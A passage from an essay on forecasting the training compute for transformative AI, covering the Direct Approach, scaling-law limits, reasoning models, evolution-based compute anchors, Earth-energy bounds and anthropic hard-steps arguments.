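Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a method that does not rely on biology. Epoch AI calls it the Direct Approach. They assumed that if a skilled judge cannot tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. The compute needed to imitate experts that well is then an upper bound on the compute needed to match their competence. The true requirement could be lower because a machine can be competent without resembling a person, just as a strong Go program may play moves that no human would choose.

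A scaling law makes it possible to calculate this bound. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, the model's excess error, L − E, equals the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge about who wrote it. The judge begins with even odds and stops at 90% confidence, when the odds reach nine to one. On the natural-logarithm scale, that takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence. One time in ten the evidence misleads the judge, so the average net amount is 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 units. A human judge notices much less than an ideal one and needs more text, by a multiple that Barnett and Besiroglu call the slowdown. The average length of text the judge needs is therefore

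k = slowdown × 1.76 / (L − E) tokens.

Epoch AI estimates that a scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens long, and its median estimate of the slowdown is 53. With these values, a model's excess error must fall to about 0.017 for it to produce a convincing paper. The best training run of 1.2 × 10²² FLOP leaves an excess of 0.38, which is 23 times too high. Reducing it that far takes about 700 million times as much compute, or roughly 10³¹ FLOP, which happens to equal Cotra's median for the short-horizon case.

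The result is very sensitive to its inputs. Making the convincing text ten times longer takes about three million times as much compute. Epoch AI's 80% range for the required length is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which alone changes the answer by thirteen orders of magnitude. Epoch AI polled its own staff to get both this range and the estimate of the slowdown. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested measuring the slowdown by paying volunteers to identify machine-written text one word at a time. They also proposed testing the method on chess and Go, where researchers know how much compute a strong program took.

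Barnett introduced the method in the post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, where he said that it bounds how hard it is to train a model to think reliably over long texts and does not predict how developers will train transformative AI. Epoch AI calls the result a soft upper bound and therefore reduces every estimate's distance from 10²⁵ FLOP to five-sevenths of its original value on a logarithmic scale, so 10³² becomes 10³⁰. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Barnett centred his own estimate on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take about three orders of magnitude.

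The bound also depends on knowing E very precisely. Suppose the fitted value is 0.02 too high, so that human text is slightly more predictable than the formula implies. The model's true excess error could then never fall below 0.02. With a slowdown of 53, the judge would need at most about 4,700 tokens on average to detect the model, so no amount of compute would be enough for the 5,600-token paper.

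### Lower error and general ability

Both methods assume that a model becomes generally capable as its error falls. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a reason to expect this. A small network with little data can rely on memorised and superficial patterns, but a large one trained on hard and varied problems eventually has to learn what produces the patterns. For example, predicting the next line of a proof well enough requires following the mathematics.

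Average error is an imprecise measure of ability. If only one token in a thousand depends on difficult reasoning, a large improvement on those tokens hardly changes the average, and a model could lower its average just as much by learning more names and phrases. The formula also describes error on internet text, most of which is not expert work, so a model that imitated this text perfectly would reproduce its mistakes.

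Ability can also rise unevenly when the underlying trend is smooth. In *StarPilot*, one of the games Hilton and colleagues studied, an agent has to learn to aim and dodge before it scores 5 or 10 points, but it then needs little extra skill to reach 15 or 20, so its score rises irregularly with compute. To get a regular trend, the researchers measured each agent by the least compute that any model in the same family needs to reach its score. A forecaster who predicts compute well on this scale may still not know which score will matter in practice.

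The formula may not hold at the scales that forecasters need. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that the loss of very large models falls more slowly than the law predicts, and propose that only one component of the loss follows a power law. According to Astral Codex Ten, the scaling laws have mostly held so far. These views are compatible if the departures are still small. But even small departures matter a great deal to the Direct Approach, because it extends the law several orders of magnitude beyond any existing training run and depends on the last few hundredths of the error.

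### Reinforcement learning and reasoning at run time

Cotra's formula and the Direct Approach both count the compute that goes into training and treat the resulting model's ability as fixed. In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The same model can do better on a hard problem by writing more, so its ability also depends on the compute it uses at run time.

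Run-time reasoning takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 10¹¹ parameters uses 10¹⁴ FLOP for a 500-token answer and 10¹⁶ FLOP if it first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning. A developer with enough compute to do this for every question may be able to use a smaller model. In Cotra's formula, training compute grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.8, because a larger model uses more compute per sample and needs more samples. If a model one-tenth the size could perform as well by doing ten times as much reasoning, each answer would take the same amount of compute, but training would take about 60 times less. Nobody has established a general rule for how much extra reasoning makes up for a smaller model, and the amount probably differs between tasks.

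Reinforcement learning also brings longer horizons into training, since a model may write thousands of tokens before getting feedback on its answer. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests estimating each phase of training separately, with a horizon of one token for learning to predict text and a longer one for later training. In a hypothetical example, a model with 10¹¹ parameters first trains on 10¹³ tokens of text, which takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It then makes a million attempts at hard problems, each 50,000 tokens long. At two FLOP per parameter per token to write the attempts and six to learn from them, this phase takes 4 × 10²² FLOP. If a million attempts were enough, long-horizon training would add less than 1% to the total. Cotra allowed for this possibility, but her long case multiplies the entire training run by the long horizon.

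METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) likewise suggested that, as tasks get longer, training after the text-prediction phase may use compute more efficiently than text prediction does. Astral Codex Ten sees a bend in 2024 in the trend for the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and attributes it to run-time reasoning. It considers the change probably too small to matter much over the many orders of magnitude that Cotra's anchors cover. That is plausible for her long case, at 10³⁸ FLOP, but a 60-fold reduction in compute would matter much more to a forecaster who expects a requirement near 10³¹.

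Reinforcement learning performance may scale with compute as predictably as text prediction does. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) rated game-playing agents on the Elo scale, which is used to compare chess players. The ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the trend predicted results with up to a hundred times more compute. The largest agent scored 54.0% on the survival game *Craftax*, a record at the time, but its training used only 10¹⁹ FLOP. These results don't show whether the same trend holds for language models that work on open-ended problems.

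Reinforcement learning makes the Direct Approach's upper bound less informative. It rewards correct answers whether or not they resemble human writing, so a model can become more competent without becoming harder to distinguish from a person. Longer reasoning also has limits. AI Futures Project describes research in which people improved their results on hard tasks by spending more time, while AI systems levelled off when a task was too hard for them. If newer systems still level off, developers will need more training or better methods before additional run-time compute can help with such tasks.

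## The compute that evolution used

Estimates from scaling laws extrapolate from training methods that have not yet produced a human-level mind. Evolution has produced one, so some forecasters estimate how much computation its history involved. They treat that figure as an upper bound on the computation needed to build AGI, reasoning that engineers should need no more than a process without foresight did.

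### The argument from evolution

Moravec compared AI to flight in 1976. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and he thought the several intelligent species on Earth should make engineers just as confident about AI. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument as two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means, and the second is that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Most disagreement is about the second premise, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years and acted on a planet full of animals.

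*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two ways of supporting that premise. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution is evidence about how hard intelligence is to find. If blind search found a workable design, such designs cannot be extremely rare, so engineers will probably find one too, by whatever method. This argument uses no figure for compute, but it needs separate evidence that engineers are good at problems of this kind. Anyone optimistic enough to expect engineers to solve even problems that defeat evolution would not need the argument.

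The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more specific. An evolutionary algorithm is a program that tests a population of candidate designs, then varies and recombines the best ones. If computers become fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to people, such a program should get similar results. Whether that will happen soon depends on how much computation the selection involved. Both arguments also assume that intelligence did not evolve on Earth by extraordinary luck.

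### Counting neurons

Much of what evolution achieved is irrelevant to AI. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry that powers living cells. Shulman and Bostrom therefore counted only the last billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. This may leave out too much, since Eric Baum argued in 2004 that some useful developments came earlier, including the way genomes are organised.

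They also counted neurons instead of animals. Testing the candidates is usually the most expensive part of an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a brain may mean simulating how it grows, learns and behaves. Insects dominate the count:

10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons each = 10²⁴ neurons.

This estimate is deliberately high because it uses the fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons, and most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Shulman and Bostrom added an order of magnitude for all other animals, which gave a total of 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. Humans hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

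To simulate a billion years in one year, a computer must run a billion times faster than life. The required speed is therefore

10²⁵ neurons × 10⁹ × (FLOP/s per neuron).

The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so multiplying the speed in operations per second by 3 × 10⁷ gives the total operations per year.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed required | Total over the year |
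|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ FLOP/s | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² FLOP |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ FLOP/s | 3 × 10⁴⁴ FLOP |
| Realistic electrical model | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ FLOP/s | 4 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP |
| Detailed model with many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ FLOP |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range of speeds as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end should be about 10³⁴. Nothing else in their calculation explains the factor of 1,000, so 10³¹ is probably a slip.

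The correction makes their conclusion slightly stronger. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers had recently taken about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, reaching 10³¹ FLOP/s would take 100 years, 10³⁴ would take 120 and 10⁴⁴ almost 190. They concluded that even another century of such progress would not be enough for a straightforward rerun of evolution.

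### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra based her evolution anchor on the computation that all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared. She dated those neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.

For the computation at any one time, she started with nematodes, tiny worms of which between 10²⁰ and 10²² are alive today. She took 10²¹ as the number and assumed 10⁴ FLOP/s for each, slightly more than the 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. Together the worms perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's 7 billion humans come close to that, at 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, but the human population was far smaller for most of its history. Cotra therefore treated the average ancestor as a worm:

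10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective gives this anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but the figure in Cotra's report is 10⁴¹.

Cotra's total is just below 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but the two estimates use different inputs. With 302 neurons per worm, her population has 3 × 10²³ neurons, each performing about 33 FLOP/s. Shulman and Bostrom count about 30 times as many neurons, mostly in insects, which she did not add to her total.

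Multiplying their neuron count by Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron and 10¹⁶ seconds gives 3 × 10⁴² FLOP. If each neuron instead needs 10⁴ FLOP/s, the average in a human brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is 10⁴⁵. An insect neuron may fall between a worm's, with about 25 synapses, and a human's, with thousands. Cotra's estimate could therefore be too low by a few orders of magnitude, although the generous allowance for insect brains may account for one or two of them.

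The top of Shulman and Bostrom's range is harder to defend. At 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, a human brain would need 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thought it very unlikely that more than that is required. Shulman and Bostrom's highest totals mostly reflect biological detail that a computer could probably leave out.

### What a programmer could leave out

A programmer trying to create intelligence could avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection favours intelligence only when it helps an animal reproduce, and larger brains use more energy and take longer to mature. Animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. Much selection also acts on unrelated traits, such as defences against parasites that keep evolving in response.

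Evolution is also an inefficient search. The same lethal mutations keep occurring, and evolution cannot use the effects of one mutation to predict those of a similar one. A species can get stuck with a design that every small change makes worse. A programmer could notice this and change the search, or set a series of gradually harder intelligence tests.

Testing fitness could also take less compute. Shulman and Bostrom thought a program might judge a creature's competence in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain for a lifetime. Cotra added that survival is a noisy measure of ability and that population size depends on ecological niche. Natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need.

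Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much all this would save and mentioned 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities. Applied to Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, these savings would leave 10³⁶, 10³¹ and 10¹⁶ FLOP. The last figure is far too low, since a single V100 chip performs 10¹⁶ FLOP in under two minutes. Saving 25 orders of magnitude is conceivable only if we start from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, which would leave 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training run used.

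Existing AI systems are evidence that the savings are large. Evolution strongly favoured animals that could recognise objects and control their movements, and machines have learned versions of both with vastly less computation. If evolution ran at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, it used as much computation in a hundredth of a second as AlphaStar's training run. Cotra argued that if machines needed as much computation as evolution did, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and jellyfish-like.

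This comparison is somewhat biased in favor of the machines, because people designed AlphaStar's network and chose its rewards, and language models learn from text that people wrote. Developers have therefore used the products of evolution to avoid repeating some of its work. They can continue to do so, which is a good reason to expect that AGI will take much less than 10⁴¹ FLOP. But this doesn't show how much compute a simulation starting from simple nervous systems would need to produce a mind.

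### Bodies and environments

Both estimates cover only brain activity. Animals evolved in the physical world, but a simulation would also have to compute some substitute for it. Using robots would avoid this extra computation, but robots act in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom noted that important evolutionary developments might then take millions of years.

They doubted that the substitute environment needed to be realistic. AI programs already learn in simple games and in worlds made of mathematical symbols. An environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might also produce intelligence faster than one that often rewards quick reflexes or sharp eyesight.

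Other critics of Cotra's anchor expect the environment to require more compute. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several of their arguments in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Jennifer Lin thought a rerun of evolution would need a complex environment, a range of possible brain designs as wide as the one evolution explored, and simulated bodies to connect the brains to their surroundings. She expected that all this could take a significant share of the total compute but gave no figure.

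Nuño Sempere suggested two existing simulations as reference points. The video game *Minecraft* needs a computer capable of about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and one simulation of the Earth's atmosphere ran on a machine capable of 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Running these machines for 10¹⁶ seconds would take 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP respectively, according to Ahuja and Schmidt. Both totals are negligible next to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

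Each of these figures, however, covers only a single simulated world, and the compute required depends on how much detail the animals need. Running one copy of *Minecraft* for every 100 square metres of the Earth's surface would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, a quarter of what Cotra allowed for brains. Running a separate copy for each of her 10²¹ worms would bring the total to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, fifty million times her whole anchor.

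An anonymous blogger went further and proposed simulating molecules, because evolution acts on DNA. The calculation allows 1 FLOP per second for each atom:

10¹⁰ people × 10²⁸ atoms × 10⁶ for other life and the environment × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁶⁰ FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt thought 1 FLOP was much too low because atoms interact with one another, but they also doubted that every atom in every person mattered to the evolution of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom agreed that a physically exact simulation would be completely infeasible and saw little reason to think anyone would need one.

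It would be useful to know how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence. Ahuja and Schmidt worked on this for about 15 hours and made little progress. A smaller world has fewer habitats and organisms, so fewer mutations occur. Simulating one isolated region is difficult because its climate depends on the rest of the planet. Skipping uneventful periods requires knowing which events mattered. They gave up partly because each simplification meant replacing evidence about what evolution did with a guess about what might have been enough.

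### A limit from the Earth's energy

Ege Erdil tried to set a limit without counting animals. Landauer's principle, which gives an upper limit for the brain, also limits how much computation the Earth's energy supply can have supported. Ahuja and Schmidt give his calculation as follows:

1. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year.
2. Erasing one bit at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, takes at least 3 × 10⁻²³ joules. The budget would therefore cover about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year.
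3. The Earth's surface is about 100 times warmer, which reduces the number by two orders of magnitude.
4. Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes another two or three.
5. Real physical systems use much more than the minimum energy, which removes four or five.
6. Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution, which removes two or three.

Erdil arrived at a bound of 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years. In his post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, he called the bound very loose but large enough to be safe.

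In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on this by replacing Landauer's minimum with the energy a person uses per FLOP. They made two estimates, one counting only the brain's energy and the other counting everything a person eats. They reasoned that both should still be upper limits, because an average joule reaching the Earth supports less computation than a joule a person uses.

| Energy cost per FLOP | Lower estimate | Best guess | Upper estimate |
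|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's minimum | 6 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 6 × 10⁴¹ FLOP | 6 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP |
| Whole human body | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 2 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |
| Human brain | 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP | 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP |

They proposed 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP as a new upper bound, a fifth of Cotra's figure. But the numbers do not seem to fit the method. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy in the system by the energy cost of one FLOP. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. Over a billion years, the Earth's energy budget would then allow

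4 × 10²⁴ joules × 10⁹ × (5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule) = 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess of 9 × 10³⁷ FLOP corresponds to 1.7 × 10²⁴ joules, or about five months of the Earth's energy. Their best guess for the whole body implies the same amount of energy. Either the calculation leaves out the billion years of evolution or it includes a very large reduction that they do not describe in their report. They published their summary as a draft and warned that it might not be fully fact-checked, so 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP is not a reliable replacement for Cotra's estimate.

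Applying the method as described gives a ceiling of 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, which is very loose because almost none of the Earth's energy powers brains. At the human brain's energy efficiency, the 10²⁵ FLOP/s in Cotra's estimate would use less than two millionths of that energy. Her estimate is therefore physically possible, but the energy limit does little to narrow it down.

### Whether evolution sets an upper bound

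Cotra used 10⁴¹ FLOP as the median of a wide distribution, though forecasters often treat it as a maximum. She expected engineers to improve on evolution but didn't lower the median, partly because her count might be too low. It omits evolution before true neurons, and simulating the DNA of very simple animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and put another 10% on requirements larger than any of her anchors implied. She assumed that if the requirements were that large, transformative AI would not arrive this century. She thought a weight of 25% on those larger requirements would be defensible but saw no good case for 50% or more.

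The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for the computation in animal brains is reasonable to within a few orders of magnitude. Rerunning evolution could take more compute than this, because the estimate excludes simulating the environment and covers only one planet's history. If most planets like Earth never produce intelligence, a single rerun would probably fail.

The figure is more convincing as a rough ceiling for engineers who do not have to copy evolution, since they can already train useful systems with a tiny fraction of that compute. But this use of the figure relies on the argument from problem difficulty, because it assumes that engineers will find a better method than evolution's. Shulman and Bostrom similarly thought that without an estimate of the possible savings, one has to fall back on that more general argument. Even with a computer capable of 10⁴¹ FLOP, somebody would still have to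 devise a search that works.

A commenter on Erdil's post thought the anchor deserved no weight, because a theory based on evolution's total computation could not have predicted the success of deep learning. Erdil replied that he was using the anchor as an upper bound, not a central estimate. Training compute had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and he did not consider the results strong evidence against a requirement near 10⁴⁰ FLOP. His distinction is sound, but the success of deep learning is still a reason to put less probability near the bound. Marius Hobbhahn, who considers evolutionary algorithms inefficient, suggested lowering the anchor's weight to 3%.

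Grok 4's training run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 14 orders of magnitude less than the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimated for evolution. Improvements in algorithms since 2020, at the rate Astral Codex Ten reports, reduce the gap to about 12 orders of magnitude, though progress in training neural networks may not reduce the compute an evolutionary simulation needs. If engineers could use ten orders of magnitude less compute than evolution did, the requirement would fall to 10³¹ FLOP, the same as Cotra's median for short-horizon training.

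## Whether our existence shows that intelligence is easy to evolve

The evolution anchor is an estimate from one planet where intelligence evolved, so it is a reasonable guide to a rerun only if planets with life usually produce intelligence. Perhaps almost none do. Even then, anyone making the estimate would live on one of the exceptions, because the other planets would have no one to make it.

This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds that produced observers can be observed. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* uses fishing to explain selection effects in general. Suppose you catch a hundred fish, all more than six inches long. If your net lets smaller fish through, you can't tell from the catch whether the pond has any.

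Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, workable designs for intelligence are common, small improvements lead from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce such brains. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces human-level brains. In either scenario, every civilisation finds that evolution produced its ancestors, so we cannot tell from our existence which scenario is true.

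The problem affects only traits that observers need. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* contrasts intelligence with sonar. People would exist whether or not bats could navigate by echoes, so finding sonar on Earth is evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. Suppose sonar exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers, and we initially think the two are equally likely. Finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

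### Two ways to reason about being an observer

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. One rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), is to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class. Your reference class is the group you count yourself as part of, such as humans or all evolved intelligent beings. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things being equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

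Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You are one of these people, you know the arrangement, and you want to know how the coin landed.

| Rule | Before you see your room number | After you find it is between 1 and 10 |
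|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads 50%, tails 50% | Heads 99%, tails 1% |
| SSA with SIA | Heads 1%, tails 99% | Heads 50%, tails 50% |

Under SSA alone, your existence is not evidence about how the coin landed, because somebody would exist either way. Learning that your number is low favours heads, since everyone has a low number after heads but only 1% do after tails. SIA favours tails by 100 to 1 before you learn your number, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that your number is low then cancels this advantage.

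Suppose that Non-hard and Hard Intelligence seem equally likely before you take your existence into account. If your reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA leaves the odds even, because every member comes from a planet where evolution succeeded. SIA multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the ratio between the numbers of observers the two hypotheses predict. Even if biologists found evidence that favored Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to 1, the odds against it would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1.

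Shulman offers an analogy that makes SIA more intuitive. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the phone book after heads, or a hundred after tails. If the show calls you, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Under SIA, existing is like getting the call. The analogy is imperfect because the people who aren't called are real, while SIA requires reasoning as though people who never existed had also been in the draw.

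Many people reject SIA because it settles factual questions with so little evidence. If you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that you live in one. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin, 2020) uses similar reasoning to argue that life can probably spread between stars, because universes where it can would have a billion times as many civilisations. Defenders of SIA accept such conclusions. SSA's weakness is that its answers depend on the choice of reference class. In the coin example, if you count only people who have found themselves in rooms 1 to 10, the low number no longer favours heads.

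Even SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. It favours hypotheses with many observers in our situation, on an old planet with no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few civilisations would be in that situation. Shulman and Bostrom also consider the possibility that most observers with our experiences live in computer simulations run by advanced civilisations. The number of simulated observers would then depend on how much of the universe's resources those civilisations control, and fairly rare civilisations could still control most of those resources. SIA therefore allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as in Hard Intelligence.

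For anyone who accepts SIA, the objection from selection effects largely disappears. Under SSA, the answer depends on the details of Earth's history.

### Hard steps and the time left on Earth

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that the Earth was about 5 billion years old and that the sun's stable lifetime was about 10 billion. The two figures are surprisingly close, since the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to how long a star burns. Carter argued that if intelligence typically evolved in far less time than the sun's lifetime, we should find ourselves on a much younger planet. An average time matching the sun's lifetime would be a coincidence. He concluded that intelligence probably takes far longer than that to evolve on average. On most planets it would then not evolve in time, and on the few where it did, it would usually appear when the planet's age was comparable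 to the limit.

Carter argued that intelligence takes so long to evolve on average because it requires a few hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so improbable that its expected waiting time far exceeds the time a planet stays habitable. One of his candidates was the origin of the genetic code.

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated the effect with locks. Someone has to open five locks by trial and error, and the average times for opening them are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Among people who open all five within an hour, the two easiest locks still take about their average times. The other three take roughly equal times, around a quarter of an hour each, although their averages range from 1 to 100 hours. These times would barely change if the hardest lock took a million years on average.

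The mathematics is short. Suppose evolution must complete n hard steps in order, and step i has a small constant chance λᵢ per year once the previous step is complete. The chance of finishing them all by time t is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

If T is the total time a planet stays habitable, dividing by the same expression for T gives the chance that a successful planet had already finished by t:

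(t/T)ⁿ.

The steps' difficulties cancel out of the calculation, so we can't infer from the timing how hard they were. On planets where all n steps occur in time, they fall like n random points in the habitable window of length T, dividing it into n + 1 gaps with an average length of T/(n + 1). The last gap is the time between the final step and the end of habitability.

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so T is 5.6 billion years. If the remaining time is a typical gap, then 5.6/(n + 1) = 1.1, and n, the number of steps, is about 4. Other numbers of steps fit less well, but the timing becomes a serious problem only if there are many more.

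| Hard steps | Average gap | Chance of finishing within 4.5 billion years, given success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 80% |
| 3 | 1.4 billion years | 52% |
| 5 | 930 million years | 34% |
| 7 | 700 million years | 22% |
| 20 | 270 million years | 1.3% |
| 100 | 55 million years | 3 in 10 billion |

Hanson's simulations gave 21% for seven steps, close to the value here. Shulman concludes that there were probably between zero and seven steps. Carter had put the number at one or two because he expected the Earth to stay habitable for as long as the sun remained stable. The estimate still depends on how long the Earth will stay habitable. If it has 1.9 billion years left, the chance for seven steps falls to about 9%.

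The timing is therefore strong evidence against a history with hundreds of hard steps, in which luck sped up evolution all the way from the first cells to people. It does not rule out Hard Intelligence, because the odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could come entirely from a single step.

The model also leaves out bad luck that causes no delay. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that cannot lead to human-level intelligence. The first nervous system to appear takes over the available niches and prevents a better one from evolving. Very few planets would then produce intelligent life, but the histories of those that did would show no unusual delay.

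### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve the same trait, provides evidence about how hard particular evolutionary steps are. Our existence required only one lineage to evolve complex brains. If several have, that is evidence that complex brains are not extremely hard to evolve, even under SSA.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The lineage of crows and ravens separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense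 of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, these cases make it unlikely that evolution needs extraordinary luck to get from simple nervous systems to learning, memory and tool use. That stage matters more to AI developers than the origin of life does, because they already have computers and do not need to invent cells. But evolution could still have needed extraordinary luck before or after that stage.

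The wormlike ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once on Earth. It may also have had less obvious features that made intelligence possible later. Eyes with very different anatomy have evolved in many lineages, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the animals inherited from a common ancestor. The brains of octopuses and people could similarly depend on an improbable feature that they share.

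No animal outside the human line has reached human-level intelligence. The brains of crows and octopuses may use designs that cannot develop much further, just as a chess program can beat any person without being a good starting point for general intelligence. However, the lack of a second intelligent species is weak evidence that the final stage of evolving human-level intelligence is difficult. Humans have caused mass extinctions and taken over the niche of the dominant tool-user. If the first species to reach this level normally does the same, most civilisations will have no rivals even where intelligence evolves easily.

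Timing also limits how many hard steps are likely to have occurred late in evolution. If there were five hard steps and the last was completed only recently, the other four would fall at random across about 4.5 billion years. The chance that two or more of those four came after the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, is 9%. The chance that any of them came after our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago, is 0.5%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that at most one hard step occurred in those 6 million years.

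In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil makes the stronger claim that the change from apes to humans was not a hard step, because it took far less than a billion years. If gaps that short were typical, there would have been on the order of a hundred hard steps, which would conflict with the time the Earth has left. But the wait for a step begins when the step first becomes possible. If only apes could have evolved human-level intelligence, the wait was indeed suspiciously short. If any animal with a reasonably complex brain could have, the wait may have lasted hundreds of millions of years, close to the average gap for five hard steps. The timing therefore cannot exclude one hard step between clever animals and people.

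Shulman thinks three main possibilities remain. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, at least from the flatworm-like ancestor onwards. That ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend, and the selection effect would hide that luck from us. Or there may be one hard step from animals such as crows to humans. In their paper, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the evolutionary argument for AI, while the self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives a mixed picture with perhaps moderate support. They therefore think selection effects weaken the argument but don't defeat it.

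### Waiting for oxygen

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason for it to have arrived so late. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that it arrived late because the Earth could not have supported human-like animals for most of its history, mainly due to low oxygen in the air.

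Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are on average 840 million years apart, close to the 930 million the model predicts for five steps. They accept that this makes the model plausible, but think changes in the environment could explain the same pattern.

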